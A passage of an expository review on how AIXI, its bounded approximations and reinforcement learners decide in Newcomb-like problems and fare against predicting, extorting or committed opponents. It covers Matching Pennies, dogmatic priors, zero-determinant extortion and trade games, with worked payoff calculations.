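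Their analysis also explains why AIXI is hard to classify as causal or evidential. A modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state into the chance of each percept following each action without changing any observable probability. This can change the causal agent's behaviour but not the action-evidential agent's, and the two always agree if only one hidden state remains. A causal agent's behaviour therefore depends on what the modeller put in the hidden state. Among the programs AIXI considers, the matching rule has no hidden state containing the opponent's move, but a simulation of the opponent does. The programs' lengths and fit with experience determine which influences AIXI more.

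### What reinforcement learners converge to

Many reinforcement learners don't represent their opponent. They estimate the reward that follows each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such value-based learners in environments that respond both to the action the agent takes and to its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

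In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not the outcome of the agent's random draw. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability $c$, that box contains 10 units with probability $c$ and is otherwise empty. The open box always contains 5 units.

$$\text{one box: } 10c\qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 10c+5\qquad\qquad \text{whole policy: } 5+5c$$

A learner that takes only the closed box 90 per cent of the time receives 9 units on average when it does, and 14 when it takes both boxes. It therefore starts taking both more often. The predictor responds by filling the closed box less often, which lowers both averages but leaves the difference at 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 units, although it would earn 10 by always taking only the closed box.

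Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about ratifiable policies, which use only actions that are best given the environment's response to the policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly favours the action it estimates to be best, any policy it converges to must be ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, only always defecting is ratifiable, because if both copies cooperate with probability $c$ but randomise independently, each earns $3c$ on average by cooperating and $1+3c$ by defecting.

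The result changes if the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, as in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues note that the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, in which rewards depend on actions. A value-based learner with enough experience of both choices finds that taking one box pays more.

What each copy learns therefore depends on the exploratory moves. If two copies use the same random numbers, they make the same exploratory moves, and each learns that cooperation brings 3 points and defection 1. If they use separate random numbers, one copy's exploratory move is independent of the other's move in that round, and each learns to defect. The same distinction should apply to MC-AIXI-CTW, which also learns what follows each action from this kind of record and made many random moves in its tests. Bell and colleagues' theorem does not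 cover MC-AIXI-CTW, because they left learners that use a model of the world to future work.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities while Death waits in the one where he predicts the traveller will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, apart from increasingly rare experiments, never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. In simulations of a modified version, a learner usually converged if it chose each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of the action's estimated value, as long as it increased its preference for higher-valued actions slowly enough.

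Learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions can avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues review usually found that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected reward, which in the example above is always to take one box.

There is little experimental evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that SARSA, a standard value-based learner, chose the action with the highest expected utility in versions of both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The theory predicts this when rewards follow actions in the ordinary way, and we can infer little from it about what the learner would do against an opponent that responds to its policy.

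The agent's behaviour also depends on how its reward is calculated. *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-Like Problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who may calculate the expected value of an action instead of waiting for its result. The overseer's decision theory then matters as well as the agent's. Suppose an overseer knows that two players are copies and scores each move by evidential reasoning. Cooperation gets 3 and defection gets 1, so even an agent that assumes independence would learn to cooperate. An overseer who reasoned causally would always score defection 1 point higher than cooperation.

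### Which theory each approximation follows

Newcomb's problem requires much less confidence in the match than the prisoner's dilemma does. Let $p$ now be the weight on the hypothesis that the closed box contains the million exactly when the agent takes one box, and $r$ the weight on the reverse. If the contents are otherwise independent of the choice, the expected advantage of taking one box is

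$$\$1{,}000{,}000\,(p-r)-\$1{,}000.$$

The agent takes one box if $p$ exceeds $r$ by more than 0.001. With $p=0.1$ and $r=0$, it would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect against a possible copy.

AIXI's critics and defenders disagree about whether it would reach even this threshold. The critics argue that an experienced agent will have learned ordinary physics, in which the contents of the box are settled before it chooses. A program in which the choice determines the contents needs an extra rule that ordinary physics lacks, so AIXI gives it less weight. For any program in which the contents are already fixed, AIXI calculates that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more.

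The defenders reply that an environment program prints its percept after reading the action, so it need not determine the boxes' contents before then. A rule that makes the contents depend on the action takes a fixed number of extra bits, and enough correct predictions will make up for them. This reply is strong when the agent faces the problem repeatedly and varies its choice, because a program needs far fewer bits to read the choice than to predict it. If the agent has always taken both boxes, its record gives no evidence that the contents depend on its choice. No theorem settles the question for a single encounter that the agent knows only from a description.

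The table shows what each design implies once the agent knows the payoffs. Except for the value-based learner's, these results are deduced from the designs, not from experiments.

| Agent | First encounter | Repeated, predictor foresees every choice | Repeated, predictor knows only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | One box if $p-r$ exceeds 0.001 | One box after enough experience of both choices | The same, because AIXI doesn't randomise |
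| AIXItl | Depends on what its candidate programs can prove | Depends on what they can prove | The same, because AIXItl doesn't randomise |
| AIξ with the independence assumption | Both boxes | Both, unless it expects one-boxing to fill later boxes | Both, with the same exception |
| MC-AIXI-CTW with random exploration | Both boxes, if earlier experience showed no link | One box after enough experience of both choices | Both boxes |
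| Value-based learner | No basis for a choice | One box | Both boxes, if it converges |

Only the AIξ agent with the independence assumption follows causal decision theory regardless of the evidence. AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW also calculate the effects of their actions, but they learn those effects from experience. When their choices have consistently matched the contents of the box, they choose as an agent following evidential decision theory would.

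Bounded approximations of AIXI differ from an evidential agent in the parasite problem. If the parasite affects other people's choices but not the agent's, the agent's own record will show no connection between petting kittens and being ill, and the agent will pet them. If the parasite does influence the agent's choices, the record will show a connection, and the agent may conclude that petting causes the illness and stop.

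## How does an opponent that can predict the agent's moves beat it?

In a game of pure conflict, an opponent that can work out the agent's move in advance can win every round. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gains nothing from the agent's losses.

### Matching Pennies against a simulator

Suppose a deterministic agent plays Matching Pennies, scoring 4 points when the coins match and 0 when they don't, against an opponent that has the agent's program. Before each round, the opponent runs that program on the history so far to predict which side the agent will show, then shows the other. The agent scores 0 in every round. If the agent tossed a fair coin instead, the opponent couldn't predict its choice, and the agent would average 2 points per round.

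In Hutter's model the agent's work tape is private, but if the agent is deterministic and its program is public, an opponent can recompute everything on the tape from the program and the shared history. Ties between equally good policies don't add randomness, because Hutter suggests taking whichever policy comes first in a fixed order.

For example, the agent could be a simple learner that counts how often the opponent has shown heads and tails, estimates the opponent's next move with the same formula as the AIξ agent of 2005, and picks heads when the estimates are equal.

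| Round | Forecast probability of heads | Agent shows | Agent expects | Opponent shows | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 2.00 | Tails | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Tails | 2.67 | Heads | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | 2.00 | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | Tails | 2.40 | Heads | 0 |

The agent always expects at least 2 points and never gets any. A learner with a longer memory would notice that the opponent alternates, but the opponent would then simulate that learner and break the pattern as soon as the learner relied on it.

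Poland and Hutter built random choices into FoE to protect it against opponents that adapt. AIξ makes none, because a planner that maximises against a fixed mixture has no motive to randomise. Let $V(H)$ and $V(T)$ be the values it assigns to heads and tails. A coin that lands heads with probability $c$ is then worth

$$c\,V(H)+(1-c)\,V(T)\;\le\;\max\{V(H),\,V(T)\}.$$

In every hypothesis in the mixture, the environment responds to the agent's moves, not to the probabilities with which it chose them, so the agent never expects more reward from randomising between two moves than from playing the better one. A minimax player, by contrast, randomises because it assumes that the opponent will respond to its whole strategy, including those probabilities.

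This changes if the agent has a third action, which is to let a physical coin toss that the opponent cannot foresee choose its move. An agent whose hypotheses let the opponent's move depend on its current action will find that it earns 0 from heads, 0 from tails and 2 on average from the coin, so it chooses the coin by ordinary maximisation. An agent built to assume that the opponent's move is independent of its current action still values the coin at the average of heads and tails, so it never strictly prefers the coin.

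Flipping a coin fully protects the agent only if the opponent can't predict the flips. Hibbard (2008), in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, notes that truly random choices win half the rounds whatever the opponent does, but an opponent with enough extra computing power will defeat pseudo-random choices. If a computer generates MC-AIXI-CTW's random numbers from a starting value, an opponent that knows the value can reproduce the agent's moves. A biased coin gives only partial protection. If the agent shows heads 70 per cent of the time, an opponent that knows this will always show tails, and the agent will average 1.2 points.

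### An opponent for every learner

Matching Pennies is one case of a general construction. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence of bits that the predictor gets wrong at every step.

1. It runs the predictor on the empty history and prints the opposite of the predicted bit.
2. It runs the predictor on the bits printed so far and again prints the opposite.
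3. It repeats the second step forever.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction. It also works against predictors that make random choices. The program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and print the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than guessing. Legg extends his results to reinforcement learners because they have to predict rewards to choose actions. In a game, the opponent runs the agent and does the opposite of what the agent expects.

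Such an opponent's program is only slightly longer than the agent's, because it consists of the agent's program plus a fixed number of extra instructions. Every simple learner therefore fails on some simple sequence, so a predictor that can learn every sequence an $n$-bit program can generate must itself be at least about $n$ bits long. AIXI has a short definition and is exempt from this result only because no computer can run it, so a computable opponent can simulate only an approximation of it.

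The opponent needs as much running time as the agent, plus a moment to reverse one bit. Against AIXItl, that is about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per round.

The computing time this takes also keeps the opponent out of the hypotheses of a planner with a time limit, just as it keeps out the planner's copy. If the agent loses forever, no other program in its class can always predict the opponent correctly either. Suppose the hypotheses are deterministic programs that predict the opponent's next move from the history, and the agent bets on the move with more weight behind it. Each time the agent loses, programs with at least half the remaining weight were wrong, and it discards them. If a program that always predicted the opponent correctly had a starting weight of 1/1,024, the agent could lose at most ten rounds.

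The argument does not cover hypotheses that use the agent's current move to predict the opponent's. One such hypothesis is that the opponent always makes the opposite move, and it predicts every round correctly here. An agent that learned this rule would know that heads and tails are both worth 0, but it would keep losing unless it could flip a coin to choose its move or leave the game.

With enough computing time, an opponent can learn to predict an agent without having its program. Hibbard considers a game between a predictor, which tries to match the other player's bit, and an evader, which tries to avoid a match. His predictor is given only a computable function $f$ such that the evader eventually needs fewer than $f(n)$ steps for its $n$th move. After $n$ rounds, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $f(n+1)$ steps on the history of the game. It keeps the programs that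 would have made all of the evader's moves so far, takes the first of them in a fixed order, and plays the bit that program gives as the next move. Hibbard proves that, against any evader within the time limit, this predictor wins every round from some point on. An evader that makes predictions in the same way but plays the opposite bit beats every predictor within the limit.

An opponent that knows the agent's design can therefore run one program instead of about $2^{n+1}$. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations, and $2^n$ exceeds that number once $n$ passes about 400.

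He calls the game an arms race for computing resources. He tested this on a modest scale with two players that learned with lookup tables. Each player's table grew when the player won and shrank when the player lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and kept them. More frequent random moves prevented this, because lookup tables cannot predict a random number generator. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) uses the game to measure intelligence. It ranks predictors by how fast the running times can grow for the evaders they learn to predict.

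An opponent can learn to predict a player that picks its program at random before the game, but not one that tosses a coin in every round. Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, study repeated Matching Pennies between programs that always finish computing their next move. Suppose a player picks its program from a known probability distribution, and 1,000 of the programs account for 99 per cent of the probability. The opponent lists those programs, predicts with the first, and moves to the next after each mistake. If the player's program is on the list, the opponent makes fewer than 1,000 mistakes and then wins every round. Either player can beat any fixed distribution this way, but only with a program that the other could beat in turn, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

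### A hash that the agent cannot check

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game that is supposed to defeat AIXItl without an opponent that simulates it. The game uses SHA-512, a standard hash function that is quick to compute but nobody knows how to reverse in practice.

1. The agent sees a 512-bit string $h$, which looks random.
2. It presses a button marked 0 or a button marked 1.
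3. It sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose hash is $h$, and gets a dollar if it pressed 1.

The strings make no difference to the payment, so the agent should always press 1. The post argues that AIXI would usually do so. The simplest explanation of the past is that the environment generates a string $s$ in each round, hashes it to get $h$, and pays for button 1. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can check that some $s$ produces the current $h$.

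AIXItl can't check this in time. It accepts only programs that provably never overestimate their value after any history, including histories in which the current $h$ is not a hash of anything. Such a program isn't allowed to count the simple explanation until it has seen $s$, after the move is over. It could instead count environments that hash strings in every earlier round but have the current $h$ written in as an arbitrary string. These environments treat the current round as special, but so do others that reward pressing button 0 this time. AIXItl can't use past rounds to distinguish the two kinds, because each new round becomes the special one. According to the post, AIXItl may therefore keep pressing 0 no matter how often it plays.

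One commenter objected that the link between $h$ and $s$ has nothing to do with the link between the button and the dollar, so if AIXItl failed here, it would also fail if both strings were random noise. The author replied that if a string turned out not to be a hash, that would be a sign that the game had changed. In his view, AIXItl treats its inability to prove that $h$ is a hash as proof that $h$ is not one.

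The author is right that noise would be easier for AIXItl. If the strings were noise, a program that rewarded button 1 in every round would not need to refer to the current round. After 1,000 rounds, an exception for the current round would take about ten extra bits to specify, so a program with that exception would be about 1,000 times less likely. In the hash game, the environments that AIXItl can count already include the bits that single out the current round. An environment could avoid this by treating every $h$ as noise, but that would take 512 extra bits for each past round.

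Both kinds of environment already treat the current round as special, so whether AIXItl presses 0 depends on how many more bits it takes to reverse the reward. If reversal takes ten extra bits, the environments that reward button 1 have about 1,000 times the weight, and AIXItl presses 1 every time. It presses 0 only if the universal machine makes the reversed reward shorter to describe. The post raises this as a possibility and says that the reversed rule seems more complicated. The game shows that evidence can fail to accumulate for AIXItl, but on an ordinary universal machine AIXItl should still press the right button.

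The commenter suggested that a better example would make the hash matter to the reward. For instance, the game could reward the agent for pressing the button that matches the first bit of $s$. AIXI could find $s$ by trying all $2^{256}$ strings, while any agent that could not reverse the hash would have to guess.

### Two boxes for sale

The agent cannot refuse to play either game, but it can decline the offer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) at no cost. A seller offers two boxes at \$1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put \$3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

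The box that the buyer takes contains money only if she predicted wrongly, so a purchase brings the buyer on average

$$0.25\times\$3-\$1=-\$0.25.$$

Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities, in the buyer's opinion, that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and $p_0$ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box is full with probability $p_0+p_2$ and the second with probability $p_0+p_1$. These add up to $1+p_0$, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. If the buyer's choice can't change the contents, that box is worth at least

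$$0.5\times\$3-\$1=\$0.50.$$

The figures are correct. With \$3 in the boxes, the seller profits whenever her accuracy is above two thirds. A less accurate seller can still profit by putting in less money. If she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts in \$2.10, the causal buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

A participant in the online discussion *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?* objected that a buyer who knows the 75 per cent figure should expect to lose. The reply was that this figure is conditional on the buyer taking the box, whereas causal decision theory uses the probability that the box is full without conditioning on the buyer's choice.

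An agent with the independence assumption built in makes the same calculation, and repeated play does not necessarily correct its mistake. Suppose the seller opens both boxes after every round. The agent counts how often each box was full, uses the same estimate as before, and plans one round at a time. Whenever it buys, at least one box is full, so its two estimates always add up to at least 1. One of them is therefore at least 1/2, so the agent expects a profit every round and buys again. It loses about \$250 over 1,000 rounds, or \$1,000 if the seller simulates it perfectly.

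This depends on what the agent sees. If the seller opens only the box that the agent bought, the agent's estimates for both boxes fall towards 1/4, and it stops buying. These estimates are wrong for the boxes in general, although they are right for the ones it would buy. The agent would not make this useful mistake if it knew that the seller always fills at least one box.

An agent that can link the contents to its choice keeps a separate record of what it finds when it buys each box. If it buys a box twice from a seller that predicts perfectly, it finds the box empty both times. It then estimates a 1/4 chance of money if it buys that box again, so it expects to lose \$0.25 on another purchase. The agent stops after losing \$2 on each box, or \$4 in total. The seller predicts that the agent will buy neither box and fills both. If the seller then opened them, an agent that assumes the contents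 are independent of its choice would take the money inside as a reason to start buying again.

The agent has a harder time learning not to buy when it explores at random and the seller can't foresee when it will do so. If she expects it to decline and it buys at random, it finds \$3. Such experiences teach the agent that buying is profitable, but once it buys deliberately, the seller can predict its choice again.

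One defence of causal decision theory that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is that a truly causal buyer would be unpredictable. They reply that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and that even people are predictable enough. An online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players.

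If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin whose result the seller couldn't predict, the buyer would make an average profit of \$0.50 instead of a loss. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin, and the seller can punish it. If she empties both boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin, buying at random loses about \$1. The causal buyer then goes back to choosing a box deliberately and loses money as before.

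Another defence is to replace the buyer's single set of probabilities with several and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. The first box can be probably empty under one set and the second box probably empty under another, so the buyer declines both. This buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. AIXItl's provably cautious estimates should have a similar effect when its candidate programs cannot simulate the seller, because the agent is certain to keep its dollar if it declines but has no guaranteed return if it buys.

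In a second version of the offer, the buyer can pay \$0.20 on Monday to avoid seeing the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, a causal decision theorist forecasts Tuesday's choice like any other event, expects to lose \$0.25 on it, and pays. This loses \$0.20 for certain, and the buyer could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. An expectimax planner with the independence assumption would refuse to pay on Monday, because it plans Tuesday's purchase with the same forecasts it will use on Tuesday and so expects to gain at least \$0.50. It would then buy a box and lose \$0.25 on average.

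### Adversarial priors

An adversary who chooses the agent's starting weights, or prior, can do lasting damage without predicting anything. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any computable policy the adversary chooses, provided that the policy's expected average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above a small threshold ε.

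The construction adds one environment, ν, to an ordinary universal mixture ξ. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, ν produces exactly the percepts that ξ predicts. After any departure from the policy, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Since ν and ξ agree while the agent follows the policy, its observations cannot change their relative weights. The agent gives ν a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so departing from the policy is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent certain that departing leads to zero reward forever.

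Suppose the policy is to defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. With payoffs divided by 4 to fit the scale from 0 to 1, mutual defection brings 0.25 a round and mutual cooperation would bring 0.75. The agent values a single cooperative move at less than 0.01 and never tries one. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior makes it predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

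The bias can be small when measured in program length. With ε = 0.01, the universal machine behind the dogmatic prior needs at most seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. Its universal machine scrambles each action with random bits from the program, so no action has an expected effect on the percepts within that lifetime. Every policy is then optimal, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

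A dogmatic prior harms the agent even without an opponent that reacts to it. Tit for tat cooperates if the agent does, and gains nothing from the agent's fear. The adversary also doesn't have to simulate the agent, so the method works against AIXI itself. But the prior stops controlling the agent if the expected reward of the policy it enforces falls close to 0, because the agent then has little to lose by deviating. By contrast, a predictor in Matching Pennies can keep a deterministic agent's reward at exactly 0 forever.

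The remedies also differ. Randomizing its moves with a coin doesn't help an agent that expects to be punished for departing from its policy, but forced exploration does, because one cooperative move that goes unpunished refutes ν. Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, an agent that adds such exploration to Bayesian planning. They warn that it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Against an opponent who never forgives, such an action would permanently lose that opponent's cooperation. Exploration doesn't help against a predictor that can also foresee the exploratory moves.

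## How can an opponent that knows the design win by committing first?

An opponent that simulates an agent wins by reacting to each of its moves. An opponent can also win without predicting any single move, by committing to a strategy and letting the agent adapt. If the agent learns how its opponent behaves and then plays the best reply, the opponent can choose a strategy whose best reply favors the opponent. It needs to know only that the agent learns this way, so the method can work even against AIXI, which no computer can simulate. Choosing moves at random does not protect the agent as it does in Matching Pennies.

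### Leader and follower

Game theorists describe this situation with a leader, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, who sees the commitment and replies as well as possible. They call it a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed competition between firms in this way in 1934. If $B(s)$ is the follower's best reply to the strategy $s$, and $u$ is the leader's payoff, the leader chooses

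$$s^*=\arg\max_s\;u\big(s,\,B(s)\big).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's strategy as given. The leader instead accounts for how the follower's strategy will change with its own. A learning agent doesn't see the commitment in advance, but can infer it over many rounds.

Suppose the leader commits to one move for the whole game. With the payoffs that Poland and Hutter used, its best choice gives these results per round.

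| Game | Leader always | Follower's best reply | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperates | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Chicken | Defects | Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Goes to its preferred venue | Go there too | 4 | 2 |
| Matching Pennies | Shows the same side | Exploit it | 0 | 4 |

Committing to a single move gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but the leader can commit to a rule instead. For example, it could cooperate in two rounds out of every five as long as the agent cooperates, and defect forever once the agent defects. A patient agent that knew this rule would comply, because it would average 1.2 points a round instead of 1. The leader would average 3.6, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

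This rule is too harsh to use on a learner, which would probably defect at least once before it found out about the punishment. To exploit a learner, a leader has to forgive the learner's mistakes.

### Holding out in Chicken

In Chicken, a player who defects while the other yields gets 4 points, and the one who yields gets 1. If both defect, both get 0. An opponent could defect until the agent has defected three times in a row, then yield for as long as the agent keeps defecting.

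Each round of resistance costs the agent the 1 point it would have got by yielding, so it loses 3 points in all. From the fourth round on, it gets 4 instead of 1 and gains 3 points a round. Over $n\ge 3$ rounds the totals are

$$\text{yield: } n\qquad\qquad\text{resist: } 4(n-3).$$

Resisting and yielding give the agent the same total after four rounds, and resisting is ahead from the fifth. Over 100 rounds, the agent would get 388 points by resisting and 100 by yielding.

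The AIξ agent of 2005 yielded for good, although it searched eight rounds ahead, which would have been far enough if it had known the opponent's rule. None of its hypotheses described an opponent that counts to three, and its estimate of the probability that the opponent will cooperate after mutual defection falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one refusal and to 1/4 after two. The evidence against resisting is therefore strongest just before resistance would have succeeded. An agent that yields at that point gets the 1 point a round that it expects, and sees no further mutual defections that could correct its estimate. Poland and Hutter describe the opponent as the "dominant defector" and attribute the agent's loss to too little exploration.

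An opponent that knows how far ahead the agent searches can choose how long to hold out. The simplified formula that accounted for the simulations implies that the agent needs a horizon of about 11 rounds to try a run of three defections, 25 for a run of four and 58 for a run of five. The opponent loses only 1 point by holding out for another round, but this more than doubles the horizon the agent needs.

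If the opponent will defect forever, yielding is correct, but the agent has to resist to find out. The opponent also takes a risk, because if the agent has committed to defecting too, both get nothing for as long as the game lasts.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found rules that exploit a learner and still forgive it. Each rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. A player who chooses these probabilities correctly can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. They call these zero-determinant strategies because the proof sets the determinant of a certain matrix to zero.

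An extortion strategy keeps the larger share of everything above the payoff for mutual defection. Their formulas give the following example for the payoffs used here.

- After mutual cooperation, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.8.
- If only the extortioner cooperated, it does so again with probability 0.5.
- If only the agent cooperated, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.3.
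- After mutual defection, it always defects.

If $s_E$ and $s_A$ are the long-run average scores of the extortioner and the agent, this strategy enforces

$$s_E-1=3\,(s_A-1).$$

Suppose the agent always cooperates. If the extortioner cooperates in a fraction $x$ of the rounds, then $x=0.8x+0.3(1-x)$, so $x=0.6$. The agent averages $0.6\times3=1.8$ points, and the extortioner averages $0.6\times3+0.4\times4=3.4$. Other ways of playing bring the agent less.

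| Agent's strategy | Agent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Always cooperate | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Tit for tat does badly because the extortioner eventually defects twice in a row, and after that neither player cooperates again. In Press and Dyson's example, where a lone defector gets 5 points instead of 4, an extortioner that takes three times the agent's surplus earns about 3.73 points and the agent about 1.91.

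Each of the four probabilities is the sum of 0.5 if the extortioner cooperated in the last round and 0.3 if the agent did. A defection by the agent therefore lowers the extortioner's chance of cooperating by 0.3 in the next round, then 0.15, then 0.075, and so on, for a total expected loss of 0.6 cooperative moves. Each cooperative move is worth 3 points to the agent, so a defection gains 1 point immediately and loses an expected 1.8 points later. This is true after every outcome, including a long run of mutual defection, so the agent always has a reason to cooperate.

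An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ submits if

$$\frac{0.9\,\gamma}{1-0.5\,\gamma}>1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad\gamma>\frac57\approx0.71.$$

Against tit for tat, the threshold was 1/3. A planner with a moving window that knows the extortioner's strategy submits if it looks at least three rounds ahead. In Chicken, the agent lost by not looking far enough ahead, but here a short-sighted agent would defect in every round. Both players would then get only 1 point, whereas the agent would get 1.8 by submitting.

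The 2005 AIξ agent never played against an extortioner, because Poland and Hutter ran their simulations seven years before Press and Dyson discovered extortion. But its hypothesis class contains every strategy of this form, and it searched eight rounds ahead, which was far enough for it to give in once it had learned such a strategy. More memory would not help MC-AIXI-CTW or AIXI escape, because Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gets the same average result as some one-round strategy.

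Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its own score. The extortioner took five times the opponent's surplus. In all ten runs they show, the opponent climbed to its maximum of 1.59 points, which gave the extortioner 3.94. They had no general proof that every such path leads to the maximum, but the opponent also reached it in the many further runs they tried.

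### Opponents that refuse

Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate and wait for a better offer. But refusing is futile, they write, if the extortioner has left its program running and is no longer there to respond.

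Refusing gives the agent some leverage, because this extortioner loses three points for every point the agent gives up. Suppose the agent plays "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 4 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. The agent then averages about 1.31 points a round, and the extortioner averages 1.92. If the extortioner switched to tit for tat and both opened with cooperation, each would get 3. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies of this kind. An extortioner facing one of them gets the most points by offering a fair split. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) argues that a player can also force an extortioner to be fairer by predicting its behaviour and defecting when the terms are unacceptable.

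In these results, the unbending player is the one that commits, and the extortioner has to learn its best reply. The results therefore don't help against an extortioner that never changes.

An agent derived from AIXI would refuse to submit to the extortioner only if it expected refusing to raise its later payoffs. Defecting earns 0.8 points a round less than submitting, while fair cooperation would earn 1.2 more than submitting. Ten rounds of refusal would therefore lose 8 points, which seven rounds of fair cooperation would recover. AIXI's mixture includes opponents that start cooperating fairly after ten refusals, so AIXI might try this if it gave them enough weight. The AIξ agent of 2005 considers only opponents whose four probabilities never change, so it would expect no such benefit from refusing.

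People sometimes refuse to give in to extortion even when refusing loses them points. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, in which computer programs earned more from human players by being generous than by extorting them. The final version of the 2015 study, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew that they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorting programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This is consistent with the idea that refusing makes sense only if the opponent might give in. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found that refusal is less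 effective if the extortioner is rewarded for coming out ahead.

Extortion also works badly as a general policy. Two players using the strategy above against each other each end up with 1 point a round. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, conclude that such strategies do not last in an evolving population, where they must often play each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion but finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations. An opponent built specifically to play against learning agents has this advantage.

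### Two games that AIXItl cannot win

In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the agent loses by adapting to a committed opponent. In 2014, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, devised two games that AIXItl loses because it cannot adapt. The opponent in each game commits to a simple rule, and the best reply involves both which moves the agent makes and how it computes them.

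The first is a trade between two robots on neighbouring squares of a simulated grid. AIXItl, the agent, runs on one robot's computer and starts on its home square with cargo worth \$1, while the opponent's robot has cargo worth \$100. After five steps, the agent's reward is the value of the cargo that robots hold on its home square. The opponent will swap cargoes only if it can be sure that the agent will keep its side of the bargain. To check this, it reads the first eight registers, or memory cells, of the agent's computer instead of trying to simulate a program as large as AIXItl. It trades only if those registers contain a particular short program that is certain to drop the agent's cargo on the next step. To win, the agent must do five things in order.

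1. It moves to the opponent's square.
2. It rewrites its first eight registers to contain the required program.
3. That program drops the \$1 cargo, and the opponent drops its own.
4. The agent picks up the \$100 cargo.
5. It carries the cargo home.

AIXItl fails at the second step because it controls only the register that holds its next action, and its program stays the same from one step to the next. It could drop its cargo at the right moment in every game, but the opponent would still find the wrong program in the registers. AIXItl will never get the \$100 no matter how many times the robots play, even though repeated play gives it the chance to learn the rules. The same would be true of AIXI, if the simulated world could contain it.

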